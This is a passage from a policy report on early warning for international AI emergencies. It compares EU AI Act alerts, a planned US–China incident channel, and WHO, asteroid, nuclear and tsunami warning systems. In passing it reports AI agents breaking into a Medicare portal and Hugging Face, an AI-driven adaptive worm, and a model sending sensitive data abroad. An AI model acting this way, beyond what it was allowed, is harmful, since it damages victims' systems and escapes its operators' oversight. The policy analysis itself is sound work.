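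Members of the public can also submit cases to the AI Incident Database (*Welcome to the Artificial Intelligence Incident Database*). The database covers a very wide range of cases. Incident 1697, for example, concerns a Californian police officer who reportedly used a licence-plate reading system to track a woman he was seeing. The archive is valuable for research on how AI harms people, but anyone looking for the first signs of an international emergency would have to pick them out from many unrelated cases.

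The reporting laws described above also depend on a developer who can see what went wrong. In *Incident Reporting Beyond Frontier Models*, a response to New York's new rules, Matias and Zhang (2026) doubt that there will always be one. They are less worried by the Hugging Face breach than by a June 2026 experiment at the University of Toronto. Researchers there showed that freely available AI models running on local machines could power a computer worm that changes its strategy as it spreads between devices. No company would be watching the logs of such a worm. Matias and Zhang therefore want independent reporting that also covers open models and the many thousands of agent tools built on them. Their argument is persuasive on detection, because a worm's victims would be the first to notice it, and today's AI laws do not require anything of victims.

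### The EU's qualified alert

The EU has the closest legal equivalent to the alert that the UN lacks. The AI Act provides for a scientific panel of up to 60 independent experts, which the Commission set up through an implementing regulation of March 2025. Under Article 90, the panel may send the AI Office a "qualified alert" if it has reason to suspect that a general-purpose AI model poses a concrete, identifiable risk at Union level or meets the conditions for the systemic-risk category. An alert on the second ground is closer to a request for reclassification than to a warning, since it could concern a model that has caused no problems.

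A qualified alert must include at least a contact point at the model's provider, a description of the relevant facts and the panel's reasons for sending the alert. The experts may add anything else they think relevant, including information they gathered on their own initiative. "Reason to suspect" is a low standard of proof, as it should be for an alert meant to start an investigation. On 21 July, for example, the experts could have written a qualified alert about OpenAI's agents from the two companies' public statements alone.

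After receiving the alert, the Commission can use powers that no UN body has. Acting through the AI Office, it first informs the AI Board, on which the member states sit. It may then demand documents from the provider, evaluate the model and request access to it, including its source code. If it finds a serious risk, it can require the provider to reduce the risk, or to restrict, withdraw or recall the model. The AI Office must tell the Board about any such measures. Article 90 allows the Commission to act on an alert but does not require it to.

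The scientific panel can also ask the Commission to obtain information from a provider, if it needs the information for its work and can justify the request. The UN Panel has to rely on voluntary disclosure. This difference probably matters more than the alert itself, because experts who can get the logs don't have to wait for somebody else's investigation, as the UN Panel did until 26 August.

The qualified alert has one serious gap as a template for an international body, because it goes only to a regulator. Article 90 does not require anyone to publish it or forward it to countries outside the EU, so the experts may have sent alerts that outsiders don't know about. A government in Africa or Asia whose hospitals use the AI model described in an alert would benefit only if the Commission acted and the provider changed the model everywhere.

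### The Key Updates

The International AI Safety Report shows how a scientific group can publish faster without legal powers. Yoshua Bengio, who co-chairs the UN Panel, also chairs this report, which grew out of the 2023 AI summit at Bletchley Park in Britain. About 100 experts contributed to the first edition, published in January 2025, and 30 countries, the UN, the EU and the OECD nominated advisers. Within nine months the group had concluded that the field was changing too quickly for a yearly report, so it began issuing short supplements called Key Updates.

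The International AI Safety Report's first Key Update, published on 15 October 2025, covered new capabilities and their implications for risk. It described how new training methods had improved models' reasoning in mathematics and programming. It also noted that some developers had added stronger safeguards because they could not rule out that their models would help somebody build a biological weapon. The second Key Update, published on 25 November, covered technical safeguards and risk management. The next full report appeared in February 2026.

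The same kind of scientists, with the same chair, published on two subjects within six weeks. They had two advantages that the UN Panel lacks. They had full discretion over the content, whereas the Panel's forty members have to reach a broad consensus, and they were updating a report they had finished only months earlier.

The Key Updates are short assessments, not alerts. Each one sums up several months of published research rather than responding to a particular event. A minister who read the October update learned that the general risk of misuse had grown, but not whether anything was happening that week. This format is probably good enough for warnings about slow changes, such as the steady improvement of AI at finding software flaws. The UN Panel's thematic briefs could do the same job if they appeared more often.

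### The US–China channel

The most direct attempt at fast warnings is between the United States and China, which build most of the leading models. On 21 September 2026, ABC News' *Bessent* (2026) reported that the United States was proposing a system for the two countries to notify each other of AI incidents that could threaten national security. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent had discussed the idea with the Chinese vice premier, He Lifeng. *U.S. to propose emergency AI notification system with China* (Brown, 2026) reported Bessent as saying that the talks covered uncontrolled AI agents and the use of AI by non-state groups for cyberattacks or biological weapons.

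Within days, Presidents Trump and Xi agreed to it in principle at their summit in Washington. ChinaTechNews' *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes both governments' announcements, which are nearly identical. Both say the two countries agreed "to establish a bilateral communication channel", for "SI incidents" in the American text and "AI incidents" in the Chinese one. Neither gives further detail on how the channel would work. A week later, Bessent was still planning to propose a notification process, which he said he thought Beijing would accept.

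In a speech in New York on 10 November, he added that either government would be able to alert the other quickly to a serious incident involving its own models, according to EconoTimes' *U.S. and China Plan AI Incident Channel for Advanced Models* (2026). The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026) quoted him as saying that the wider dialogue should also "prevent a misunderstanding between our two systems".

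The best argument for a US-China hotline is that it could prevent misunderstanding. If an American company's AI agents broke into a Chinese power company during a test, Beijing might take it for an attack by the US government. The Straits Times' *What to expect from US-China AI safety talks* quotes the researcher Christopher LaRoche, who raised this problem in the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists and called a hotline "a step in the right direction". A phone call explaining that a test had gone out of control would be useful even if the two countries hadn't agreed beforehand on what counts as an incident.

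The meeting in Shenzhen on 18 and 19 November, during the Asia-Pacific Economic Cooperation (APEC) summit, seems to have done little to advance the channel. The Straits Times' *Xi embraces Trump as China’s best option to contain chip row* reported that the Chinese account of the talks promised greater cooperation on AI, but that the leaders announced no major breakthrough. Rediff's *Humans Will Always Control AI In Military Situations* (2026) quotes the Chinese news agency Xinhua as reporting that Xi told Trump the two countries should work together to prevent security risks and keep AI under human control. On 20 November, Bessent counted among the trip's major achievements an agreement between the two presidents that humans should always take part in military decisions that involve AI, according to The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent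 says*.

Before the meeting, Stephen Wu, the founder of an investment fund, told AFP that what matters is who sits at each end of the line and whether the text defines an "incident". He asked whether the term would include a stolen model, an intrusion that used AI or a market crash. A case Bessent raised shows why the answer isn't obvious. He said that Kimi, a Chinese model, had sent sensitive Chinese data to Anthropic. The model and the victim were both Chinese, but Anthropic, an American company, may well have known about it before Beijing did. If each side warns only about its own models, it isn't clear that anybody would have had to give a warning.

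Lee and Hedlin consider the other problem more urgent. Companies in both countries do not currently provide the information the channel would carry. In the United States, this is because no federal law requires them to report it. If the OpenAI agent that broke into an Australian government portal in June had broken into a Chinese one instead, OpenAI would have known by 12 August, but no federal law would have required it to tell the US government. A hotline would not have helped if American officials did not know about the break-in.

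China has almost the reverse problem. Its government has broad authority over technology companies, and its internet regulator recently began to require safety tests and safeguards against loss of control. But Lee and Hedlin write that several ministries and agencies share supervision, that some of them lack technical skill, and that many of the best experts work at private institutes with no right to inspect a company's internal records. Officials could probably order a company to hand over its logs, but they might not know which ones to request.

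Trump has also made clear that he would limit what he shares. "I'm not looking to open it up," he said after the September summit, arguing that a country in the lead has no reason to, as CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* reported. This need not prevent a basic alert, because a country can warn a rival that a model has escaped without showing how the model works. But it makes either side less likely to send the technical details that a defender needs.

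Even if both governments solve these problems, the channel will still be bilateral. An alert from Washington to Beijing about a dangerous agent would not inform the more than 190 other countries, and the September announcements don't provide for passing it on to them or to the UN.

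## What does the World Health Organization's emergency system show?

For infectious diseases, governments have already agreed on much of what the US–China channel for AI lacks. The International Health Regulations, which bind 197 states, require governments to report dangerous outbreaks to the World Health Organization (WHO), which can warn all the others. After the 2003 SARS epidemic, member states rewrote the Regulations in 2005 and gave WHO's Director-General the power to declare a "public health emergency of international concern". Directors-General made nine declarations between 2009 and May 2026. One came months late, governments largely ignored another for weeks, and critics called a third an overreaction.

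### From signal to notification

Suppose that a provincial hospital admits a dozen patients with a pneumonia that its doctors can't identify. When the report reaches the health ministry, officials must assess it with a decision instrument in Annex 2 of the Regulations. For a few diseases, such as smallpox and SARS, a country must report even a single case. For an unidentified pneumonia, the officials answer four questions:

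1. Is the impact on public health serious?
2. Is the event unusual or unexpected?
3. Is there a significant risk that it will spread internationally?
4. Is there a significant risk that other countries will restrict travel or trade?

If the answer to any two of the four questions is yes, the country must notify WHO. Officials don't need to know what the disease is or how many people it will kill. An unexplained cluster of cases near an international airport could qualify on the second and third questions alone. The fourth question reflects the Regulations' other purpose, avoiding unnecessary interference with travel and trade.

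A country has 24 hours to notify WHO, but this period starts only when officials have finished their assessment. WHO (2023) compiled proposals from several countries, including India, Russia and the United States, to limit the assessment to 48 hours. The adopted Article 6, as printed in the Council of the EU's *International Health Regulations (2005)*, has no such limit. An annex contains a weaker commitment, listing the ability to assess urgent reports within 48 hours among the capacities that countries should build. A slow ministry can therefore delay a notification without missing the deadline, much as a slow AI developer can under the AI reporting laws.

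Every country must also name a focal point, an office that WHO can reach at any hour. WHO shares the contact details with all the other countries, and governments confirm them every year. Britain's is the UK Health Security Agency (UKHSA). UKHSA's *International Health Regulations 2005 UK National Focal Point communications protocol* explains that the law requires notification only of potential international emergencies, but it encourages officials to discuss other significant events with WHO. Such an arrangement is cheap, and it could have kept OpenAI's email about the Medicare breach from sitting in a public inbox for a day and a half.

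### When a government stays silent

Governments have reasons to keep quiet about an outbreak, because tourists may cancel trips and trading partners may close their borders. China concealed the extent of SARS for months. Article 9 of the revised Regulations therefore lets WHO use reports from other sources, such as newspapers, doctors and foreign governments. It also requires countries to tell WHO within 24 hours about evidence of a risk outside their own territory, such as an infected traveller who has just arrived. WHO may therefore learn about an outbreak from neighbouring countries even if the government concerned hides it.

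Before acting on an unofficial report, WHO must ask the country concerned to verify it. Under Article 10, the country has 24 hours to give at least an initial reply and whatever information it has. WHO also offers to help assess the danger. If the country refuses and the risk is large enough, WHO can share what it knows with other countries.

Article 11 requires WHO to send countries, as soon as possible and in confidence, the information they need to protect themselves. In practice, focal points read it on a password-protected website. When a government has itself notified WHO of an event, WHO generally may not share that information with other countries until it has confirmed the information or declared an emergency, or until another of the article's conditions is met, such as the affected country being unable to contain the outbreak. WHO may also inform the public if news of the event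 is already circulating and people need an authoritative account.

These rules are a compromise. A health minister is more likely to report an outbreak early if she knows that her report won't immediately be made public, and in return WHO accepts some delay in publicizing it. WHO's power to use unofficial reports limits how far a government can exploit the confidentiality rule, which does not cover what WHO learns from a newspaper.

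### Bulletins and declarations

Most outbreaks do not lead to an emergency declaration. The public usually hears about them from WHO's *Disease Outbreak News*, an online bulletin on confirmed emergencies and events of potential concern. A typical item describes the known cases, gives WHO's view of the risk and offers advice. In this report's terms, it is an alert with an advisory attached. These items have no legal effect, and WHO staff can publish them without convening a committee.

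A declaration is a formal decision by the Director-General. The event must be extraordinary, endanger other countries through the international spread of disease, and potentially require a coordinated response. Under Article 12, the Director-General consults the affected country and weighs the scientific evidence, the risk of spread and the non-binding advice of an Emergency Committee. The Director-General picks the committee's outside experts for each event from a standing roster. The affected government can present its case to the committee but has no veto.

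After declaring an emergency, the Director-General can issue temporary recommendations on matters such as screening at airports. These expire after three months unless the Director-General renews them. WHO's *Notification to States Parties of amendments to the International Health Regulations (2005)* (2024) contains the current legal text, which defines temporary recommendations as "non-binding advice", so governments don't have to follow them even during a declared emergency.

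### Four declarations

| Outbreak | WHO first learned of it | Declaration | Days between |
|---|---|---|---|
| H1N1 influenza | 18 April 2009 | 25 April 2009 | 7 |
| Ebola in West Africa | 23 March 2014 | 8 August 2014 | 138 |
| COVID-19 | 31 December 2019 | 30 January 2020 | 30 |
| Mpox | 7 May 2022 | 23 July 2022 | 77 |

The H1N1 declaration was the first under the new Regulations and the fastest of the four. Director-General Margaret Chan made it on the day the Emergency Committee first met, when laboratories in Mexico and the United States had confirmed only about two dozen cases of a new swine flu. Most of the later criticism concerned her decision on 11 June to raise WHO's separate pandemic alert scale to its highest phase, which activated vaccine contracts in several European countries. That scale measured how widely a virus had spread, but not how ill it made people. When most patients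 recovered quickly, a committee of European parliamentarians accused WHO of causing a waste of public money, and journalists revealed that some of its advisers had worked for drug companies.

A review committee under Harvey Fineberg, then president of the US Institute of Medicine, reported on the affair in 2011. It found no evidence of malfeasance or of direct commercial influence on WHO's decisions. But it criticised WHO for lacking a consistent way to describe severity, and for keeping the names of the Emergency Committee's members secret during the pandemic. WHO had wanted to protect them from outside pressure, but the secrecy made the suspicions worse. The review's broadest conclusion was that the world was badly prepared for a severe pandemic.

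Researchers needed years to establish how serious the 2009 H1N1 pandemic had been. Laboratories confirmed about 18,500 deaths, but researchers later estimated that between 150,000 and 575,000 people had died in the first year. A body that issues an alert about AI should expect similar disputes about severity, and it would be better placed to respond if the alert had stated separately how far the danger had spread and how much harm it was doing.

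WHO made the opposite mistake with Ebola in 2014. Guinea reported the outbreak on 23 March, and WHO published a bulletin the same day. A week later the medical charity Médecins Sans Frontières called the outbreak unprecedented, and a WHO spokesman publicly disagreed. In June the charity warned that the outbreak was out of control. Senior WHO staff discussed declaring an emergency that month but worried that doing so would anger the affected countries and damage their economies, according to internal documents that the Associated Press obtained in 2015. The Emergency Committee did not meet until August. By then there had been about 1,700 cases and more than 900 deaths, and over 11,000 people eventually died.

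A panel led by Barbara Stocking, a former head of the charity Oxfam GB, called the delay unjustifiable. The outbreak had been public knowledge since March, and doctors on the ground were describing it in alarming terms. The failure was in deciding whether to issue a warning, a step that rests with a person who has the authority to do so, and not in detection or evidence.

The COVID-19 outbreak tested almost every article in turn. On 31 December 2019, WHO's office in China found a statement about cases of pneumonia in Wuhan on a local health authority's website. WHO asked China for verification the next day, and Chinese officials replied on 3 January, after the 24-hour limit. WHO published a bulletin on 5 January. The Emergency Committee met on 22 and 23 January but could not agree on whether to support declaring an emergency. Several members thought it was too early for a declaration, which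 they described as "restrictive and binary". Director-General Tedros Adhanom Ghebreyesus waited to declare an emergency until the committee met again on 30 January and supported it. By then, countries other than China had found fewer than 100 cases.

An independent panel led by Helen Clark and Ellen Johnson Sirleaf, former leaders of New Zealand and Liberia, concluded in 2021 that WHO could have declared the emergency a week earlier. It was harsher about February 2020, which it called a lost month because most governments waited instead of testing travellers and buying protective equipment. Many acted only after 11 March, when Tedros used the word "pandemic", which then had no legal meaning in the Regulations. The week the committee lost in January was a small part of the total delay, so a faster procedure at WHO would probably not have changed the outcome much unless governments had also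 acted sooner.

By 2022 Tedros was less willing to wait for agreement. That June, the Emergency Committee advised him not to declare an emergency over mpox, a viral disease that was spreading in dozens of countries where it had been rare. When the committee met again on 21 July, nine members opposed a declaration and six supported one. Opponents pointed to the small number of deaths, and some feared that a declaration would increase the stigma against gay and bisexual men, who made up most of the patients. Tedros declared an emergency on 23 July, arguing that the virus was spreading fast in ways scientists did not yet understand well.

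The mpox declaration of July 2022 was the first time a Director-General had overruled the majority of the emergency committee. The Regulations allow this, and it may be the most important difference between WHO's procedure and that of the UN's AI Panel, which works by consensus. Under a consensus rule, WHO would not have declared the mpox emergency when it did. Whether that would have been a mistake is debatable, since the outbreak receded within months and few patients died. But a system designed to avoid missed alarms needs somebody who can decide when experts are divided.

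### The missing middle level

The complaint about a "binary" declaration was already familiar in 2020. In June 2019 the Emergency Committee declined for the third time to call an Ebola outbreak in the Democratic Republic of the Congo an international emergency, although the outbreak had killed 1,346 people and just reached Uganda. allAfrica's *WHO Under Pressure Over Ebola Response* quotes the acting chair, Preben Aavitsland, saying there was "really nothing to gain" from a declaration but potentially a lot to lose. Some countries would probably have restricted travel in response. Jeremy Farrar, then head of the research charity Wellcome, answered that a declaration would have brought political support and money that the response lacked. Tedros declared an emergency the following month.

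Aavitsland and Farrar could both have been right about the effects of a declaration. It warns the world of a danger, attracts funds and tends to provoke border closures, and a committee can't choose one of these effects without the others. This encourages members to wait until the danger is large enough to justify all three, by which time a warning is less useful.

Reviewers have therefore repeatedly proposed an intermediate level. Stocking's panel suggested one in 2015, a 2016 review of the Regulations named it the International Public Health Alert, and the divided COVID-19 committee asked for something similar in January 2020. In the negotiations that followed the pandemic, states considered and rejected an "early action alert" for events that were not emergencies but still required recommendations from WHO.

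An intermediate level would have had its own problems. Countries might have closed their borders at the lower level too, and a Director-General under political pressure could have used it to put off a full declaration. The Fineberg review had found the six-phase pandemic scale of 2009 needlessly complex. Still, the main objection to the yes-or-no declaration remains unanswered. The bulletins fill part of the gap, because they can appear on the first day, but they attract far less attention from heads of government than a declaration does.

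States did add a level at the top. Under amendments in force since September 2025, the Director-General can declare a "pandemic emergency" for a communicable disease that meets four further conditions. The first three are that the disease has spread widely in several countries, is exceeding the capacity of their health systems, and is causing substantial social or economic disruption, though a high risk is enough for each of these. The fourth is that it requires rapid international action involving whole governments and societies.

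The new level was added because governments in February and March 2020 paid more attention to the word "pandemic" than to the formal declaration. It would not have helped West Africa in 2014, where the problem was getting any declaration at all. It also does not apply in every country, because eleven, including the United States, have rejected the 2024 amendments, although most of the eleven are only waiting for their parliaments to approve them.

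### The Ebola declaration of May 2026

Tedros first used the amended Regulations on 17 May 2026, for an outbreak of Ebola disease in the DRC and Uganda. WHO's *Epidemic of Ebola Disease caused by Bundibugyo virus* (2026) shows that he knew little about the outbreak at the time. Laboratories had confirmed eight cases in the Congolese province of Ituri, where officials suspected 246 more. Two apparently unconnected travellers from the DRC had tested positive in Kampala, Uganda's capital, within a day of each other.

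WHO inferred from this incomplete evidence that the outbreak was probably much larger than recorded. Eight of the first 13 samples had tested positive, a high share if the virus were rare, and at least four health workers had died. No approved vaccine or treatment existed for this species of the virus. WHO acknowledged that it was very uncertain how many people had the disease and treated that uncertainty as a reason to act. It also decided that the event did not meet the conditions for a pandemic emergency.

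Tedros declared the Ebola emergency before convening the Emergency Committee. The Regulations allow this if the affected governments agree, and he had consulted both health ministers. He told the World Health Assembly that he was the first Director-General to do so, according to allAfrica's *DRC-Uganda Ebola Emergency Followed IHR Procedures*. By the time of his speech, two days after the declaration, laboratories had confirmed 30 cases in Ituri, and there were more than 500 suspected cases.

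The committee met that same day and agreed with him, as WHO's *First meeting of the IHR Emergency Committee* (2026) reports. The recommendations that followed on 22 May differed by group of countries. WHO rated the risk as very high for the DRC, high for Uganda and the surrounding region, and low for the rest of the world. It did not recommend flight bans or refusing entry to travellers. The advice therefore provided some of the gradation that the declaration lacks.

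The speed led to one small error. The first version of the declaration reported a confirmed case in Kinshasa, the Congolese capital. A second test came back negative, and WHO corrected the text the same day, adding a note that showed the old sentence next to the new one. The error did no visible harm, partly because the argument for a declaration did not depend on the Kinshasa case.

The declaration did not stop the epidemic. WHO (2026) reported more than 11,000 cases and 5,400 deaths across eight Congolese provinces by 17 November. Uganda, however, quickly brought its outbreak under control and had found no new cases since 16 July, according to WHO's *Second meeting of the IHR Emergency Committee* (2026). Both countries had received the alert on the same day, but Uganda had two known cases while the DRC had hundreds in a war zone. This comparison cannot show how much worse either outbreak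 would have been without the early declaration, but it does suggest that a prompt alert helps most in a country that the danger has only just reached.

### What transfers to AI

Some parts of this system would work for AI without a new treaty. Governments could name focal points for AI incidents, and the UN could keep the list up to date. The UN could also routinely publish short bulletins on AI events, so that it could share information without declaring an emergency. One official could be authorized to issue an urgent alert, which a committee of experts would review within days, as happened at the WHO in May 2026.

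Annex 2 would also be fairly easy to adapt. When Hugging Face announced its breach in July 2026, nobody outside the company could have judged how serious the damage was. But the event was clearly unusual, and it could plausibly spread to other countries, because companies everywhere use the platform and nobody knew who controlled the agent. Those two "yes" answers would have been enough for a notification, even though the cause was still unknown.

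Verification is much harder to copy. A laboratory can usually establish within a day or so whether a patient has Ebola, though a first result may be wrong, as in Kinshasa. A hospital has no comparable test for whether an intruder in its network is an AI agent, or which company's model it runs on. In the Hugging Face case, that information came from OpenAI's own files.

WHO also has the advantage of case counts. Epidemiologists can estimate how fast a disease is spreading from the number of new patients each week, and they know roughly how long an infected person takes to fall ill. The number of known AI incidents depends heavily on which companies have searched their logs, so a sudden rise may only mean that somebody has started looking. Past incidents may also be a poor guide to future ones, because a developer can switch off thousands of agents at once or release a new model that behaves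 differently from the last. A criminal who is misusing an AI model can also read an alert about it, a problem WHO doesn't have when it warns about a virus.

The largest gap is the duty to report. WHO can ask a government to verify an outbreak because it happens on that government's territory, in hospitals the government can usually inspect. An AI incident may involve a developer in California, a data centre in Norway and a victim in Australia, and it isn't obvious which government should notify the others. A treaty could assign the duty to all three, much as Article 9 requires countries to report risks they discover abroad. But a government can only report what it knows, and in the Medicare case OpenAI knew of the breach weeks before Australia did. A duty on states to notify the UN of AI incidents would achieve little unless national laws also required companies to notify their governments.

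## What do nuclear, asteroid and tsunami warnings show about fixed thresholds?

The WHO's Director-General has to judge case by case whether an outbreak warrants declaring an emergency. Astronomers and tsunami centres instead agree beforehand on a number, such as a 1% chance that an asteroid will hit the Earth, and send an alert when a measurement passes it. Nuclear regulators have a treaty duty to warn their neighbours and a well-known severity scale, but no numerical threshold that obliges anyone to issue a warning.

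### Asteroid 2024 YR4

The International Asteroid Warning Network (IAWN) links observatories and orbit specialists in 28 countries. It notifies the UN and the space agencies when an asteroid larger than about 10 metres has more than a 1% chance of hitting the Earth. The UN's Office for Outer Space Affairs then informs the member states. These criteria date from 2017, and for years no asteroid met them.

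A telescope in Chile discovered the asteroid 2024 YR4 on 27 December 2024, two days after it flew past the Earth. *Lessons Learned from Near-Earth Asteroid 2024 YR4* (Borzych, 2025), a review for NASA, describes what followed. The first calculations gave a chance of about 0.05% that the asteroid would strike on 22 December 2032. Three centres, at NASA, at the European Space Agency and in Italy, calculate such figures independently. They checked one another's data but kept their own methods, and in late January their figures had reached 0.5%, 0.99% and 0.89%. On 27 January all three agreed that the chance had passed 1%.

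IAWN sent its first formal notification two days later, and the UN office passed it to governments on 30 January. IAWN's *Potential for Impact of Near-Earth Asteroid 2024 YR4 on 22 December 2032* (2025) put the chance of impact at 1.3% and the asteroid's size at 40 to 90 metres, large enough to cause blast damage up to 50 kilometres away. According to the notification, the chance of impact could climb to a couple of tens of percent, but would more likely fall back below 1%. Astronomers could follow the asteroid until early April, and then not again until June 2028.

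On 4 February the network's steering committee decided to send another notice if the chance of impact rose above 10%, fell below 1%, or was still above 1% when the asteroid faded from view, according to the minutes (IAWN, 2025). For smaller changes, people could follow the centres' websites and NASA's posts on social media.

NASA's estimate peaked at 3.1% on 18 February, when the other two centres had 2.8% and 2.3%. It fell below 1% within three days. IAWN kept watching to make sure, and sent an all-clear on 24 February. IAWN's *Final Notification* (2025) put the chance of impact at 0.004% and ruled out any significant risk for the next century.

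This rise and fall is normal. The places where the asteroid could be on the critical day, given the observations so far, form a long, thin strip in space. In this example, the lengths of the strip are invented, but they give percentages close to the real ones. The strip is at first a million kilometres long and lies across the Earth, which is about 12,700 kilometres wide. If every position is equally likely, the chance of a hit is 12,700 divided by 1,000,000, or about 1.3%. New observations rule out the ends of the strip. If 400,000 kilometres remain and the Earth is still inside, the chance is about 3.2%, although the asteroid has not changed course. More observations shorten the strip until it no longer touches the Earth, and the chance drops to almost zero. For an asteroid that was going to hit, the chance would have kept rising towards 100%.

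The climb to 3.1% was not very surprising. If an estimate of 1.3% is sound, the expected value of any later estimate is also 1.3%. The chance that the estimate ever reaches 3.1% is therefore at most 1.3 divided by 3.1, or about 42%, though it can be close to that.

Journalists often asked why the number kept changing. Borzych found that most of the coverage was factual, with a few exceptions. One newspaper redrew the possible impact zone on a map so that the zone crossed several countries that were not in danger, and some minor papers copied the map. His review is NASA's assessment of its own publicity. It also looked at articles rather than at what readers believed, so it can't show how worried people were. The possible impact was almost eight years away, which left plenty of time for a correction.

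The notification was technically a false alarm, but IAWN had never claimed that the asteroid would hit and had explained at the start that it would probably miss. With a threshold of 1%, nearly all asteroids that only just qualify for a notice will miss.

The threshold was less useful to astronomers. NASA's radar could have measured the orbit very precisely, but the asteroid was within its reach only until about 29 December, and nobody had confirmed by then that it deserved attention. IAWN has since experimented with an automatic alert for specialists at level 1 of the Torino scale, which ranks asteroids by their chance of impact and the damage they could do. Asteroids reach that level two or three times a year. It makes sense to alert astronomers at a lower threshold than governments, because astronomers only have to point a telescope.

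A fixed rule also covers only the danger it was written for. After the all-clear for Earth, the chance that the asteroid would hit the Moon rose to 4.3%. Such an impact might affect satellites, but nobody had told IAWN to monitor lunar impacts. IAWN's *2024 YR4* (2026) reports that observations in February 2026 reduced this chance to zero.

### Nuclear accidents

When a reactor at Chernobyl exploded on 26 April 1986, the Soviet government told other countries nothing for two days. Workers at a Swedish nuclear plant detected the radioactivity first. Five months later, governments adopted the *Convention on Early Notification of a Nuclear Accident*, which now has 136 parties according to the OECD Nuclear Energy Agency.

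The convention applies when an accident may send radioactive material into another state in amounts that could matter for safety there. The country with jurisdiction over the facility or its operator must then "forthwith notify" the states that the accident may physically affect, either directly or through the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA). This offers an answer to which country should give notice of an AI incident, a question that WHO's rules leave open. If a similar treaty had covered the OpenAI agent that broke into Australia's Medicare portal, the United States would have had to give notice.

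The treaty's weakness is that it leaves so much to the country with the most reason to stay quiet. It requires notification "forthwith" but sets no deadline in hours, and it doesn't define the level of radiation above which a release counts as significant. In the autumn of 2017, European countries learned of a cloud of radioactive ruthenium only because their own monitoring stations detected it. Researchers traced it to the southern Urals, but Russia denied that an accident had happened there, and no government ever accepted responsibility. Since the amounts over most of Europe were harmless, a government could argue that the duty to notify had never applied.

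The International Nuclear and Radiological Event Scale (INES) rates events from 1 for an anomaly to 7 for a major accident. Japan's regulator raised its rating of the Fukushima accident twice within a month. On 12 March 2011, a day after the tsunami struck the plant, it provisionally rated the accident at the first reactor as Level 4. *Fukushima-Daiichi Events Provisionally Rated INES Level 5* (Dalton, 2011) reported that the regulator raised the provisional rating to Level 5, "accident with wider consequences", on 18 March. On 12 April the regulator raised the rating to Level 7, the same level as Chernobyl.

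The last change, to Level 7, came from new calculations. Japan's industry ministry (METI) reported in *INES (the International Nuclear and Radiological Event Scale) Rating on the Events* (2011) that two official bodies had estimated the total release at 370,000 and 630,000 terabecquerels. Level 7 starts at several tens of thousands. NucNet's *Fukushima-Daiichi INES Rating Increased To Level 7* explains that the regulator had also begun rating the three damaged reactors as a single event instead of separately. Chernobyl released about ten times as much but has the same rating, because the scale has no higher level.

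When the provisional INES rating for Fukushima-Daiichi rose to level 7, many people could easily have concluded that the plant was getting worse. In *Comments on INES level 7 tentative estimation for Fukushima-Daiichi Accident*, the Atomic Energy Society of Japan tried to explain that nothing had changed there at the time and that radiation around the site was gradually falling. IAWN's figure also rose while the asteroid stayed on the same path, but IAWN had warned its readers beforehand that this could happen. The word "provisional" doesn't indicate which way a rating might move, or why.

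Japan ordered everyone within 20 kilometres of the plant to leave on 12 March, when the accident was still rated Level 4, without waiting for a higher rating. The IAEA's *The Use of the International Nuclear and Radiological Event Scale (INES)* (2014) advises against basing an emergency response on the scale, because officials rate events after the fact. In this report's terms, an INES rating is a very short assessment, and it makes a poor trigger for an alert.

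Japan was also responsible for rating the accident. France's nuclear regulator publicly put it at Level 6 in mid-March, while the official rating was still Level 4. On 12 April the IAEA (2011) confirmed that Japan had submitted the Level 7 rating. The IAEA's role expanded after the accident and now includes analysing the potential consequences of a nuclear emergency as well as sharing information about it.

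### Tsunamis

Tsunami centres have minutes to decide whether to issue a warning, while astronomers have weeks. A large undersea earthquake shakes seismometers around the world long before its waves cross the ocean, so the centres can estimate its size and location almost at once. They can't yet know how far the seabed moved, which determines the size of the tsunami. They base their first warning on the earthquake and revise it when coastal gauges and deep-sea sensors measure the waves.

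The Pacific Tsunami Warning Center in Hawaii sends its first threat message for shallow undersea earthquakes of about magnitude 7.1 or more. Messages for larger earthquakes cover longer stretches of coast. Outside American territory, each government decides whether to evacuate its own coast.

The earthquake off Kamchatka, in Russia's far east, on 30 July 2025 shows how quickly early estimates can change. The first estimates put its magnitude at 8.0, and twelve minutes after the shaking began, Japan's Meteorological Agency forecast waves of up to one metre. Seismologists then raised the magnitude to 8.7, and later to 8.8, which means the earthquake released about 16 times as much energy as first estimated. About an hour after its first notice, the agency raised its forecast to three metres, and local authorities told nearly two million people to move to safety.

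The highest wave that Japan measured was about 1.3 metres. The agency lowered its warnings that evening and cancelled the last of them the next afternoon. Chile told 1.4 million people to leave the coast, and at first recorded waves of about 60 centimetres. But the tsunami flooded the port of Severo-Kurilsk, near the earthquake. Evacuation was therefore justified there but may have been unnecessary elsewhere, and nobody could have known this in the first hour. The precautions also did harm, since a woman in Japan died when her car went off a cliff as she was driving to higher ground.

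Unnecessary tsunami evacuations have been common. American tsunami scientists have estimated that about three quarters of the warnings in the 50 years after the late 1940s preceded waves that did no serious damage. Better sensors have helped prevent some of them. In November 2003, after an earthquake off Alaska, a deep-sea sensor measured a wave only about two centimetres high, and the warning centre cancelled its alert. The US government estimated that this saved Hawaii from an evacuation that would have cost $68 million.

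An estimate that is too low can do more harm. In March 2011, the Japanese agency issued its first warning three minutes after the Tohoku earthquake, which caused the Fukushima disaster. Its quick method could not distinguish the very largest earthquakes, so the agency estimated a magnitude of 7.9 instead of 9.0 and forecast three-metre waves for two of the worst-hit prefectures. It doubled that forecast 25 minutes later, but some people had lost power and never heard the correction. Since 2013, the agency's first warning for a potentially enormous earthquake has described the expected waves in words such as "huge", with heights in metres given later.

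### Devices worth copying

| | Asteroids | Nuclear accidents | Tsunamis |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trigger | Over 1% chance of impact, over about 10 metres | Possible cross-border release that matters for safety | Undersea earthquake of about magnitude 7.1 or more |
| Who warns | IAWN, through the UN | The state responsible for the facility | A regional centre, then national agencies |
| Status of first figures | A probability that IAWN expects to change | Provisional rating | Estimate from seismic data alone |
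| Updates | At thresholds set beforehand | At "appropriate intervals" | Roughly every hour |
| End | Formal all-clear | Information that the emergency is over | Explicit cancellation |

With a numeric trigger, people argue about when to warn before anyone knows whose interests a warning will hurt. The estimated chance that asteroid 2024 YR4 would hit Earth passed 1% a week after a new administration took office in Washington, and Borzych notes that the new officials did not know the notification procedures. NASA's staff could follow a written directive rather than persuade those officials that the asteroid mattered.

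The all-clear is just as useful, because governments can accept a low warning threshold, such as a 1% chance, if they know that the same sender will tell them when the risk has passed.

### Could AI have a numeric trigger?

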